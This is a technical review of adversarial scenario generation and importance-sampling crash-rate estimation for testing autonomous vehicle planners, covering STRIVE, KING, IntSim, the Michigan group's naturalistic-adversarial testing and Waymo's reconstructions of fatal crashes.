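The constant α sets how strongly the search pushes the stand-in to drive plausibly. The crash term then uses the stand-in's path. At the end of the searches against a rule-based planner, the stand-in's position differed from the planner's by an average of 1.23 m, less than a third of a car's length. A search with ten vehicles took 6 to 7 minutes. A simpler method without the stand-in was about 40 times slower because it had to rerun the planner to estimate the effect of each change.

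### Discarding crashes that no driver could avoid

If several cars box in the ego vehicle, every planner will crash, so the scenario doesn't help improve any of them. STRIVE therefore runs a second search, which keeps the other vehicles' hostile movements fixed and adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector to find a plausible path without a collision. If the search finds no such path, STRIVE discards the scenario.

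Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 recorded scenes and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful crash. Their rule-based planner, which replanned five times a second but could not change lanes, crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. The second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of those crashes, so about 24% of the scenes produced an avoidable crash. A replay of the human drive, which could not react to other vehicles, crashed in 43.7% of the altered scenes. Crashes in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind were the least likely to have a solution, because the driver in front can do little to prevent them.

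Two related methods check for avoidability in other ways. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) tests complete driving systems by altering one vehicle's movement and simulating what the lidar would then register. It keeps the altered vehicle clear of the path that the human driver took, so at least one safe path always remains. In these open-loop tests, the system receives 1 second of sensor data and commits to a 5-second plan. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searches in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. It calculates how changes in steering and acceleration affect the vehicles' positions, but saves time by leaving out how the planner's reactions would affect the result. It checks for avoidability by having a rule-based expert driver attempt each scenario, and the expert could not solve about 20% of them.

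All three checks use information that a real driver would not have. Suppose a parked car pulls out 20 m in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. A driver who takes 1 s to react has only 5 m left, and no ordinary car can stop in that distance. But STRIVE's second search is given the parked car's whole path, so it can find a solution in which the ego vehicle slows down before the parked car starts to move. KING's expert also received privileged information about the other vehicles. A crash that passes one of these checks is avoidable in the sense that a safe path existed, but a driver may not have been able to recognise the danger in time.

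### Why a fixed path works against only one planner

STRIVE, AdvSim and KING run the planner many times and adjust the adversary after each run. Once the search is over, the adversary follows a fixed path, like a vehicle in a log replay. The path may not work as intended against another planner or a new version of the same one.

Suppose a search has found a crash in which another car, the adversary, runs a red light and hits planner A's car. The adversary starts 60 m from the crossing point and drives at a steady 10 m/s, so it arrives after 6 s, at the same time as planner A. Planner B drives more slowly and arrives after 8 s, when the adversary is already 20 m past. Planner B passes this test even if it never checks for cars that run red lights, so the pass gives false confidence in planner B.

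Planner C enters the junction after 3 s and gets stuck behind a queue, with the adversary still 30 m away. Even a driver who had missed the red light would probably notice a stationary car ahead. After taking 1 s to react, the driver could stop in the remaining 20 m by braking at 2.5 m/s². The adversary does not brake, so it hits planner C, and the crash is a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues measured how well AdvSim's scenarios carried over from one driving system to another. IL copies human driving directly, while the other three systems also detect other road users and predict their movements. The table shows how often each system crashed within 5 s:

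| Scenes tuned to crash | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

NMP crashed three times as often as P3 in scenes tuned to NMP, but less often than P3 in scenes tuned to P3. Scenes tuned to IL were slightly easier for PLT and P3 than the original scenes. A library of found crashes is therefore a poor basis for ranking planners, especially if the search used one of the planners being ranked.

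Running a new search against each planner does not solve the problem, because a low figure may mean either that the planner is safe or that the search was bad at finding its weaknesses. IL would look best by this measure, with 25.2%, although it crashed most often in the original scenes.

A fixed path can also exaggerate the benefit of a repair. Hanselmann and colleagues collected scenarios in which their planner always crashed. After they trained it further on only ordinary traffic, its crash rate in held-out scenarios fell from 100% to 57%. They note that a planner may get through some of the scenarios just by driving in a different style, without getting better at avoiding collisions. Training that included the hostile scenarios reduced the rate to 29%. Only the difference between 57% and 29%, about 40% of the total fall, is clearly due to the hostile scenarios.

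### Adversaries that respond during the test

A *responsive* adversary adjusts its movement while the planner drives. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that tracks the ego vehicle's approach and changes the other vehicles' speed or route so that the intended conflict still occurs. If the chosen adversary can no longer arrive in time, the controller assigns the role to another car. In the red-light example, the controller would slow the adversary down so that planner B also had to deal with it.

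Rong and colleagues divided each of six situations, such as a red-light violation or a sudden lane change, into three stages. They tuned their controller and three other methods on one rule-based planner, then tested them on a more assertive and a more cautious version of it. Only their controller completed all three stages in every situation. A scripted method did so only for overtaking. The test covered just two versions of a simple planner, but its scoring solves a problem with fixed paths, which can give a planner credit for avoiding a hazard it never met. It records separately whether the intended conflict occurred and how the planner handled it.

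A responsive adversary can also be unfair, because it may keep adjusting until no driver could avoid a crash. Rong and colleagues control this with a time-to-collision setting. In a left-turn scenario, the planner became more successful as they raised the setting from 0 to 2 s in 0.5 s steps.

*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions*, by Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), presents another method, IntSim, which separates the adversary's goal from how it drives. IntSim first estimates the ego vehicle's path and calculates a path for the adversary that meets it. The calculation favours accelerations that are common in human driving and requires the adversary to stay on the road. IntSim keeps only the end point of this path. A motion model trained on ordinary driving then steers the adversary to that point, while the other vehicles react to both cars.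 In the nuScenes tests, IntSim repeated this process twice a second. A rule-based planner crashed in 26.4% of scenes with IntSim, compared with 1.6% of the original scenes.

Other methods use the diffusion models that also serve as ordinary simulated drivers, but guide each of the model's many small steps towards a collision. SAFE-SIM (2024) is one example. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RiskFlow* that these repeated shifts can build up into jerky or off-road driving, and that taking many steps is slow. RiskFlow's network instead produces a complete set of accelerations and turning rates in one step. The method then adjusts them 30 times to bring selected vehicles closer to others, with a penalty for leaving the road. The simulator carries out the first half-second, and the process starts again. RiskFlow took 49 s per scene, compared with almost 4 minutes for CCDiff and 18 minutes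 for CTG++, both diffusion methods.

*Tree search* builds a crash one action at a time. Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, simulated traffic in four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong. The search steers one vehicle, and all the others respond according to an extended version of the IDM rule. At each point, it tries the action with the highest value of

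Q + C × √(ln N / n)

Q is the action's average reward so far, N is the number of times the search has reached this point, n is the number of times it has tried the action, and C sets how much it explores. After 100 visits, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.07 × C, and one tried 50 times gets 0.30 × C, so the search is more likely to return to actions it has rarely tried. Deeper in the tree, the search subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, which favours actions that have reliably worked well. The reward counts collisions and deducts points for violent manoeuvres.

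This search produced a collision in 85% of 2,000 runs. The search steered the vehicle that crashed, and that vehicle never crashed when it followed the ordinary driving rule. The 85% therefore measures how often the search can make a car crash in this traffic. The runs did not test a separate planner. To test one, developers would have to put it in control of one of the other vehicles.

### Crash rates and unrealistic driving

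A search can easily raise its crash rate by letting the adversary drive absurdly. Huang and colleagues showed this by testing four versions of IntSim against a replayed human drive. The "crude goal" in the table is a point between the adversary's position and a random point on the ego vehicle's expected path. The last column shows how much the adversary's jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) differs from that of real vehicles.

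| Version | Crashes | Adversary leaves the road | Difference in jerk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Motion model without a hostile goal | 1.4% | 9.0% | 0.79 |
| Motion model with a crude goal | 75.9% | 20.3% | 6.07 |
| Calculated path, without the motion model | 45.6% | 9.9% | 0.81 |
| Calculated goal and motion model (full IntSim) | 40.6% | 9.9% | 0.35 |

The crude goal's crash rate was nearly double the full method's, but its adversary left the road twice as often and drove much more jerkily. By the same measure, the recorded vehicles left the road in 9.4% of scenes, probably because of errors in the data or an overly strict test. The full method's off-road rate was only half a percentage point higher than that, while the crude goal's was almost 11 points higher.

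Rempe and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared STRIVE with a simpler search that controlled one vehicle's acceleration directly, without a traffic model. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the adversary's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the simpler search. With STRIVE, the adversary also hit the edge of the road in fewer scenes (10.8% compared with 16.5%). They compared the methods only on the replayed human drive, because the simpler search was too slow with a planner that reacted.

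*RiskFlow* compares its method with STRIVE, but the way it measures realism and collisions limits what the comparison shows. When each method steered five vehicles, STRIVE scored 0.86 for causing collisions and 0.32 for realism, while RiskFlow scored 0.55 and 0.74. Half of the realism score measures distance from the recorded paths, so a vehicle that leaves its path to cause a crash scores lower, however naturally it drives. The collision score counts crashes between any two vehicles, and the comparison did not test a planner.

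RiskFlow's own results also suggest that hostile guidance causes few of its collisions. Without guidance, the network produced collisions in 44% to 51% of scenes, depending on how many vehicles it controlled. The complete method produced collisions in 39% to 46%. Among the versions that penalised leaving the road, hostile guidance raised the rate by only one or two percentage points. Most of these collisions therefore probably result from ordinary errors by a traffic model that cannot yet drive safely, and a planner's developers would learn little from them.

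None of these measures compares the simulated crashes with real ones. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compares 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public collection, with 282 real collisions that companies had reported to the California authorities. The companies' vehicles were all driving autonomously at the time.

| Share of collisions | Real | Simulated |
|---|---:|---:|
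| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario used rain and clear weather equally often, so the high share of rain is no surprise. The real figures are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on where and when the companies chose to test. Song and colleagues also compared individual collisions and found that the simulated ones were generally similar to real ones. The collection thus contains believable types of collision in the wrong proportions, and those proportions matter much more for estimating a crash rate than for finding a fault.

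The comparison covers only weather, lighting, the road surface, road conditions and the type of collision. A simulated rear-end crash on a dry road in daylight would count as matching a real one even if the simulated car had braked harder than any real car can. Whether adversaries drive like real drivers before a crash remains largely untested.

### What a found crash proves

A crash found by search proves that the planner has a fault if three conditions hold: another driver could plausibly behave as the adversary did, a competent driver could have avoided the crash with the information available at the time, and the simulated car moves and brakes like the real one. STRIVE's filters only partly address the first two conditions, so an engineer still has to examine each crash.

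The share of scenes in which a search finds a crash depends heavily on the search method, so it does not estimate how often the planner would crash on the road. Hanselmann and colleagues ran several search methods against the same planner in the same 240 scenarios, with the same computing time for each. The least effective method found a crash in 30% of the scenarios, random search in 67% and KING in 83%.

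The number of crashes of each type also doesn't show which type is most common in real traffic. If a search finds 50 crashes with drivers who run red lights and two with drivers who merge slowly, red-light crashes may just be easier to find. Estimating a crash rate requires the probability of each driver's behaviour in real traffic. STRIVE's plausibility term can't provide that probability, because the traffic model learned from recordings without collisions and the search largely exempts the adversary from the term. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their scenarios are likely to occur often. Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed a way to estimate crash rates by reweighting the results of adversarial tests, but it requires a model of how often real drivers behave in each way.

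Defenders of crash searches can reply that developers need faults to fix, not rates. An engineer can learn what to change from a recording of the planner driving into a merging car, but not from a rate of one crash per million miles. Rempe and colleagues used their scenarios in this way. Many of the crashes that no adjustment of the planner's settings could prevent were head-on or from behind, which pointed to the planner's inability to change lanes. They already knew about this limitation, so the result shows that STRIVE can expose a serious fault, but not that it found a new one.

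KING provides better evidence that finding crashes helps to improve a planner. Training on a mixture of hostile and ordinary scenarios reduced the planner's crash rate at a set of busy junctions from 17.5% to 8.1%. After training on ordinary scenarios alone, the rate was 19.5%. CARLA's designers created these junction scenarios, so the planner had learned more than how to avoid KING's own adversaries.

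The defence is weaker when a repair makes ordinary driving worse. Rempe and colleagues adjusted their planner's settings using both hostile and ordinary scenes. Its crash rate in hostile scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but in ordinary scenes it rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. If all crashes count equally, this change reduces the total only if scenes like the hostile ones make up more than about 7.5% of driving:

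share × 17.2 > (1 − share) × 1.4, which gives share > 1.4 / 18.6 ≈ 0.075

Real traffic is almost certainly less dangerous than that, so the new settings would probably cause more crashes than they prevented. Rempe and colleagues solved this by adding a second group of settings and a learned component that switches to it when a crash seems likely. This reduced the crash rate in hostile scenes to 54.3% and left the rate in ordinary scenes at 4.6%. Without such a solution, developers need to know how often the dangerous situation occurs to decide whether a repair is worthwhile.

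## The University of Michigan's method for estimating crash rates

Henry Liu's research group at the University of Michigan developed a way to estimate the crash rate in natural traffic from the results of a hostile test. The researchers track how much more often each dangerous action happens in the test than in real traffic, and discount each crash accordingly. This can reduce the simulated mileage needed by a factor of thousands. However, the method requires knowing how often dangerous actions happen in real traffic, and recordings of real driving contain few of them.

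### How a hostile test can give a natural crash rate

Let x again stand for everything the other road users do during a run, p(x) for its probability in natural traffic and A for a crash. The crash rate is the sum over everything they might do:

P(A) = Σ P(A | x) × p(x)

The direct way to estimate it is to simulate natural traffic n times, count the crashes and divide by n. If crashes are rare, almost every run is uneventful. *Importance sampling* instead draws the runs from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous behaviour is more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

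P(A) = Σ P(A | x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

With n runs drawn from q, the estimate is therefore

P(A) ≈ (1/n) × (the sum of p(x) / q(x) over all runs that ended in a crash)

The ratio p(x) / q(x) is the *weight* of a run. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for everything that could lead to a crash in natural traffic.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in has a probability of 0.0001 per encounter in natural traffic, and the test raises this to 0.1. Each cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 runs, the ego vehicle meets 100 cut-ins and crashes in 50 of them. The estimated crash rate is

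50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005 per encounter

In natural traffic, it would take about a million encounters to produce the same 50 crashes.

Now suppose that real drivers cut in like this three times as often, with a probability of 0.0003. The test still produces 100 cut-ins and 50 crashes, but the correct weight is 0.003 and the true crash rate is 0.00015, three times the estimate. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce the estimate's standard error from about 14% to 1.4%, but would not correct this bias.

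### Natural traffic with hostile moments

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this idea to continuous motorway driving. They took the natural probabilities from two Michigan projects that had fitted ordinary cars with recording equipment. They used only daylight driving on dry motorways at 20 to 40 m/s, which gave them more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

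Each simulated driver chooses one of 33 actions every second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The probability of each action is based on how often recorded drivers chose it in a similar situation, for example at the same speed and distance from the car ahead. If every driver follows these probabilities, the result is naturalistic traffic.

To make the traffic hostile at selected moments, the program calculates a *criticality* for every action that a nearby vehicle could take:

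criticality = natural probability of the action × probability that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle

Testers have to approximate the second factor because they usually don't know how the planner works. Feng and colleagues used a stand-in that follows the IDM and MOBIL rules. Suppose the car in the next lane has a natural probability of 0.001 of moving across in the next second, and the stand-in would crash in 20% of such cases. The criticality is then 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. If the car ahead has a probability of 0.01 of braking hard, and this would cause a crash in 0.5% of cases, its criticality is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005. The program therefore selects the car in the next lane and lets all the others behave naturally.

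The selected car draws its action from a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour:

q(action) = ε × p(action) + (1 − ε) × (criticality of the action / total criticality of the car's actions)

If ε = 0.5 and cutting in is the car's only dangerous action, the probability of a cut-in rises from 0.001 to about 0.5, so a cut-in has a weight of about 0.002. If the car stays in its lane, the weight is 0.999 / 0.4995 = 2. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its critical moments.

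A poor stand-in makes the test slower but does not bias the result. It may lead the program to choose the wrong moments, so the test needs more runs, but the weights still correct for the program's choices. Errors in the natural probabilities do bias the result, because the weights are calculated from them.

### Results in simulated motorway traffic

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated ego vehicles in 400 m runs. AV-I followed the IDM and MOBIL rules, and AV-II had learned to drive by trial and error. The table shows how many runs each test needed before the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

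| | AV-I | AV-II |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Runs needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed with hostile moments | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

The program changed about 1.7% of the actions of vehicles near AV-I and 1.5% of those near AV-II. These changes made AV-II crash in 4.6% of runs, compared with about once in 6 million runs in natural traffic. An average crash in the hostile test was therefore weighted as about 0.0000035 of a crash. After weighting, the rates of all five types of collision agreed with those in natural traffic within the margin of error.

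This agreement shows that the weighting works, but both rates came from the same simulator. Feng and colleagues also compared the results with human drivers in the United States, who average 479,000 miles between crashes on highways. They concluded that AV-I was about as safe as a human driver and AV-II was safer. But they had checked their natural traffic only against recorded speeds and distances between vehicles, not against a real crash rate, so the comparison with human drivers is weak.

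The choice of traffic model can strongly affect such a comparison. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), also from the group, describes an ego vehicle that followed IDM and MOBIL for 5 million runs, about 1.2 million miles, in each of two kinds of traffic. It crashed 276 times in traffic based on recorded driving and never in traffic from the SUMO simulator, whose rules are designed to avoid accidents.

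That is about one crash every 4,500 miles, more than a hundred times the rate of AV-I, which followed the same two rules. The settings of the two ego vehicles and their roads may have differed, so the gap does not prove that either traffic model was wrong. It does show that a figure such as 513,000 miles per crash means little unless the simulated traffic that produced it has been checked.

### When a few runs decide the result

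Weights can also make an estimate unstable. In the example with ε = 0.5, the weight doubles at every critical moment when the selected car behaves normally, so after ten such moments it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a car then cuts in and causes a crash, that run counts as about two crashes, as much as roughly 1,000 runs in which a car cut in at the first opportunity and caused a crash. Such runs are rare, so an estimate can appear stable until one occurs.

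The problem would be much worse if the test changed the behaviour of every vehicle all the time. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes an overtaking scenario that lasts at most 20 s but involves more than 1,400 variables, about 400 of which are actions. If the ratio of natural to test probability were only 1.02 for each action, the run's weight would be 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or almost 2,800.

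Feng and colleagues avoid this by changing the actions of one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They justify the choice with US crash statistics for 2018, in which about 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. They also prove that the variance then depends mainly on the few actions the program changes, provided these actions determine most of the crash risk. The proof assumes that the changed actions are independent of everything else. This is only roughly true in traffic, where a car's ability to cut in, for example, depends on the gaps other drivers leave.

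The short runs also helped, because the program changed fewer than two actions on average in 400 m, whereas a ten-mile trip would contain more than 50. The amount of testing required still varied. When Feng and colleagues repeated the AV-II test ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number of runs was between 2,270 and 9,400, well below the 23,200 behind their main result. The reduction for the same vehicle was thus between 6,000 and 62,000 times, depending on the settings and on chance.

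### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 program estimated danger by breaking traffic down into simple situations, mainly one car following another. In more complicated traffic, a neural network could learn by trial and error which actions are dangerous, but nearly all of its attempts would end without a crash. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng, Sun and colleagues presented a solution called *dense reinforcement learning*, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data.

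To see why this helps, consider a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the network changes after each run by

change = R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here R is the reward for the whole run, and gₜ is the adjustment that would make the action at moment t more likely. If a simulated driver is far from the ego vehicle, its action has no effect on whether a crash follows. Over many runs, the term for that moment averages to zero, but in a single run it pushes the network in a random direction.

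Suppose a run has 1,000 moments, only 10 of them are critical, and every moment adds the same amount of independent noise. Removing the other 990 reduces the variance of the change to the network to a hundredth without altering its average. The network then needs about a hundredth as many runs to learn equally well. Dense reinforcement learning also joins the remaining moments together, so the network can link a crash directly to the last decisions that could have caused it. It removes the uneventful moments only from training, and simulated drivers still pass through them and behave naturally in the test.

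A well-trained network also lowers the variance of the crash estimate, because it learns to produce the crashes that contribute most to the natural rate. But it can learn only from moments that the program classifies as critical. If the program does not classify the start of an unusual chain of events as critical, the simulated drivers will behave naturally at that point. The weights will still be correct, but the resulting crash will be as rare as in natural traffic, so the test will probably miss it.

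Michigan Engineering's own article, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), gives the reduction in test miles as 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, but its headline gives a factor of 1,000. The *Nature* study reports a range of 1,000 to 100,000. These factors measure how much sooner the test reaches the crash rate that the simulated natural traffic would eventually give, so even a test that is 100,000 times faster can give the wrong crash rate.

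### A real car among virtual traffic

Because they needed far fewer miles of driving, the researchers could also use a physical car. They installed Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a test vehicle and drove it at Mcity, the university's urban test track in Ann Arbor, and on the American Center for Mobility's highway track in nearby Ypsilanti. The other vehicles existed only in a simulation, which tracked the real car's movements. The virtual drivers responded to those movements and sometimes became hostile. A virtual car could cut in front of the real one and cause a virtual collision without damaging anything.

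Such a test replaces the simulated test car with a real one, including its brakes, steering and delays. The same model still controls the other drivers, so they are no more realistic. The test also leaves out most of perception, because cameras and lidar cannot detect simulated cars. The simulator has to send their positions to the driving software.

In the group's larger follow-up study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drove a Lincoln MKZ with a newer version of Autoware at Mcity and found that the car did too little to avoid dangerous situations. In separate track tests, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software passed two tasks, one involving another vehicle and one involving a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Two tasks are much too few to estimate a crash rate, but the researchers had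 limited resources and aimed only to show that their methods work with physical cars.

### What recordings of ordinary driving leave out

Even a large set of recordings can contain too few examples of dangerous driving to show how often it happens. The 14,000 lane changes in the 2021 study came from many combinations of speed and distance, so few can have been close to a crash. If a particular dangerous cut-in appears three times in the data, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed figure to almost three times that figure. The margin of error that Feng and colleagues used to decide when to stop testing leaves out this uncertainty, because it measures only how much the simulated results vary between runs.

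The test never includes an action that is absent from the recordings, because that action's natural probability is zero. The set of actions available to simulated drivers also excluded braking harder than 4 m/s², although a car can brake about twice as hard in an emergency on a dry road. The test could therefore have missed a planner that follows too closely to avoid a crash when the car ahead makes an emergency stop.

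The traffic may also have been less aggressive than real traffic. In 2,000 km of natural traffic, no car cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of either ego vehicle. At 30 m/s, that is a gap of 45 m, and drivers on busy motorways regularly move into smaller ones. This makes it hard to accept Feng and colleagues' explanation that such cut-ins were absent because they are rare.

The simulated drivers, like SimNet's, also have no memory of earlier moments, which limits the method. If a crash requires three mistakes in a row, each with a probability of 0.001, the model gives the sequence a probability of one in a billion. A real driver who is drunk or looking at a phone is likely to make several mistakes in a row, so the model may greatly underestimate how often such crashes happen.

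Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a lot of driving data and that they tested it only on simplified motorways. They expect sensors in vehicles and beside roads to make data cheaper, and they say that others can improve their traffic model. More data would help with cut-ins and other common manoeuvres, but crashes are so rare that the group later used official crash records for them instead.

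### Matching real crashes at a roundabout

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built a traffic model called NeuralNDE for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. Roadside sensors recorded vehicle movements there, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 provided the number, type and severity of crashes. The real crash rate was 1.21 per 10,000 km.

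A neural network learns from the recordings to predict how all the vehicles will move. On its own, it produces far too many crashes, as did earlier learned models such as SimNet. NeuralNDE therefore checks each prediction for a collision in the next 0.4 s. It lets some of these collisions happen, and a second network prevents the rest by adjusting the vehicles' movements as if a force were pushing them apart.

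To decide how many to allow, Yan and colleagues ran the simulation, compared its crash rate with the real one and adjusted the share of collisions they accepted:

new share = old share × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

If they accepted 10% and the simulated rate was four times too high, the new share would be 2.5%. They repeated this until the simulated and real rates were close, then adjusted the share for each type of crash. For example, if side-on collisions made up 60% of real crashes but only 40% of simulated ones, they would accept 1.5 times as many of them.

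After about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 km, almost exactly the real figure. Yan and colleagues used the real crash rate and crash types to set the model, so the matches on both show that the adjustment worked, not that the model predicted them. The severity of the crashes and the pattern of near misses are better evidence because the model was not directly adjusted to match them. Both were close to the real data. The near-miss comparison included the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it.

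This is still far from showing that NeuralNDE can predict an autonomous vehicle's crash rate, because Yan and colleagues did not test one. The recordings and crash reports both came from human drivers, and an autonomous vehicle may get into different kinds of conflict. If it often forces its way into the roundabout, the second network might move other cars out of its path in ways real drivers could not, which would make the vehicle seem safer than it is.

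The result also depends on having detailed crash data for the location. Yan and colleagues also reproduced a German roundabout, but only its normal driving. To show that the method could extend to a small road network, they used traffic from the SUMO simulator instead of real data, so this experiment tests whether the model can copy another simulator. Crash rates from one place do not apply to another. The Ann Arbor roundabout has about 65 times as many crashes per mile as the Michigan average that the group used in its next study.

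### The 2026 estimate for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the whole Mcity track, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. It produces crashes by having simulated drivers make human errors. At each step, a driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for some time. The driver can then cut in dangerously, fail to yield at a roundabout or run a red light. Because the error lasts, it also partly solves the problem of simulated drivers having no memory.

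The researchers began with a survey of crash causes, which attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to poor decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. They then adjusted the probability of each error until the simulated crashes matched Michigan records. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. As with NeuralNDE, the adjustment was meant to produce this close match. Liu and colleagues had no real data for checking the density and speed of traffic at Mcity.

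The method then makes the dangerous errors more common and gives the resulting crashes less weight to compensate. An earlier version, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), multiplied the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, so a crash that followed one such error would count as about 1/3,000 of a crash.

Autoware's estimated crash rate in the test was 3,010 per million miles, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if the natural probabilities were wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware would be far more dangerous than a human driver in this traffic. But for a vehicle about as safe as a human driver, an error of that size could reverse the conclusion.

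Autoware's high crash rate also makes it an easy case for the method. It crashed once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulated traffic would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, and there was little need for importance sampling. The 2021 experiments tested the method on much safer vehicles, but only with simple planners on a motorway.

Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 driving tasks, in a format similar to a driving examination, and it passed six. It collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of those in which an oncoming vehicle entered its lane. It had no collisions in the cut-in task, but in 79% of runs it was extremely cautious before the other car moved across. Part I warns that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes.

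The tests showed that Autoware could stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. This finding did not depend on the weights.

### Drivers who behave differently around an autonomous vehicle

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently near an autonomous vehicle, and that NeuralNDE may need further development to account for this. The whole programme has the same limitation, because its natural probabilities come from human drivers responding to one another. Simulated drivers can react to the speed and position of the vehicle being tested, but only as if a person were driving it.

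Real drivers might learn that a driverless taxi always gives way and cut in front of it more often. If they did so three times as often, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes could be a third of the true rate. Drivers might instead keep their distance from an unfamiliar vehicle, which would make the estimate too high. Adjusting the model to match more crashes between human drivers would not show which of these happens. The researchers would need recordings of people driving near autonomous vehicles to measure how often they do each, and might have to update those frequencies as people got used to the vehicles.

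## Waymo's simulated crash tests and its record on the road

Waymo has published results from simulated crash tests and its crash record on public roads, so outsiders can compare its simulations with real driving. Its published tests put the software into a dangerous encounter and compare the outcome with what a human driver did or might have done. Unlike the Michigan group's tests, they do not estimate a crash rate. Waymo also runs the public challenge for simulated drivers, but in its best-known crash test the other driver cannot react.

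### Fatal crashes rebuilt in Chandler, Arizona

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo now runs driverless taxis. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. They then excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers, because Waymo's car could not realistically take their place. They also excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph and roads that did not match Waymo's maps, which left 72 crashes.

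An outside engineering firm worked out how the vehicles had moved, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, the cars' data recorders. The engineers did not know that Waymo would use the results, or for what purpose, so they had no reason to make the reconstructed crashes easier to avoid.

In each crash, Scanlon and colleagues identified an *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, and in most cases a *responder*, who had to deal with it. If a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, that driver is the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder. The researchers put Waymo's software in each role that a passenger car had played, which gave 91 simulations.

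The researchers timed the Waymo car to reach the collision point together with the other car if neither reacted. Starting the software from the human driver's position would not have ensured this, because the software drives differently. If the human had been speeding, a Waymo car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later, perhaps after the other car had gone. The timing prevents false confidence in a planner that avoids a scripted hazard only by arriving late. Each run began with the other car beyond the range of the Waymo car's sensors, and from there the software drove as it normally would.

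| Type of crash | Initiator: avoided | Responder: avoided | Responder: less severe | Responder: unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Rear-end | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

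The software's perfect result in the initiator role shows only that it did not repeat the original drivers' mistakes, which were running red lights, drifting out of their lanes or turning into gaps that were too small. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, the sample contains only mistakes that people make, so it cannot show how often the software would start fatal crashes in ways that people don't.

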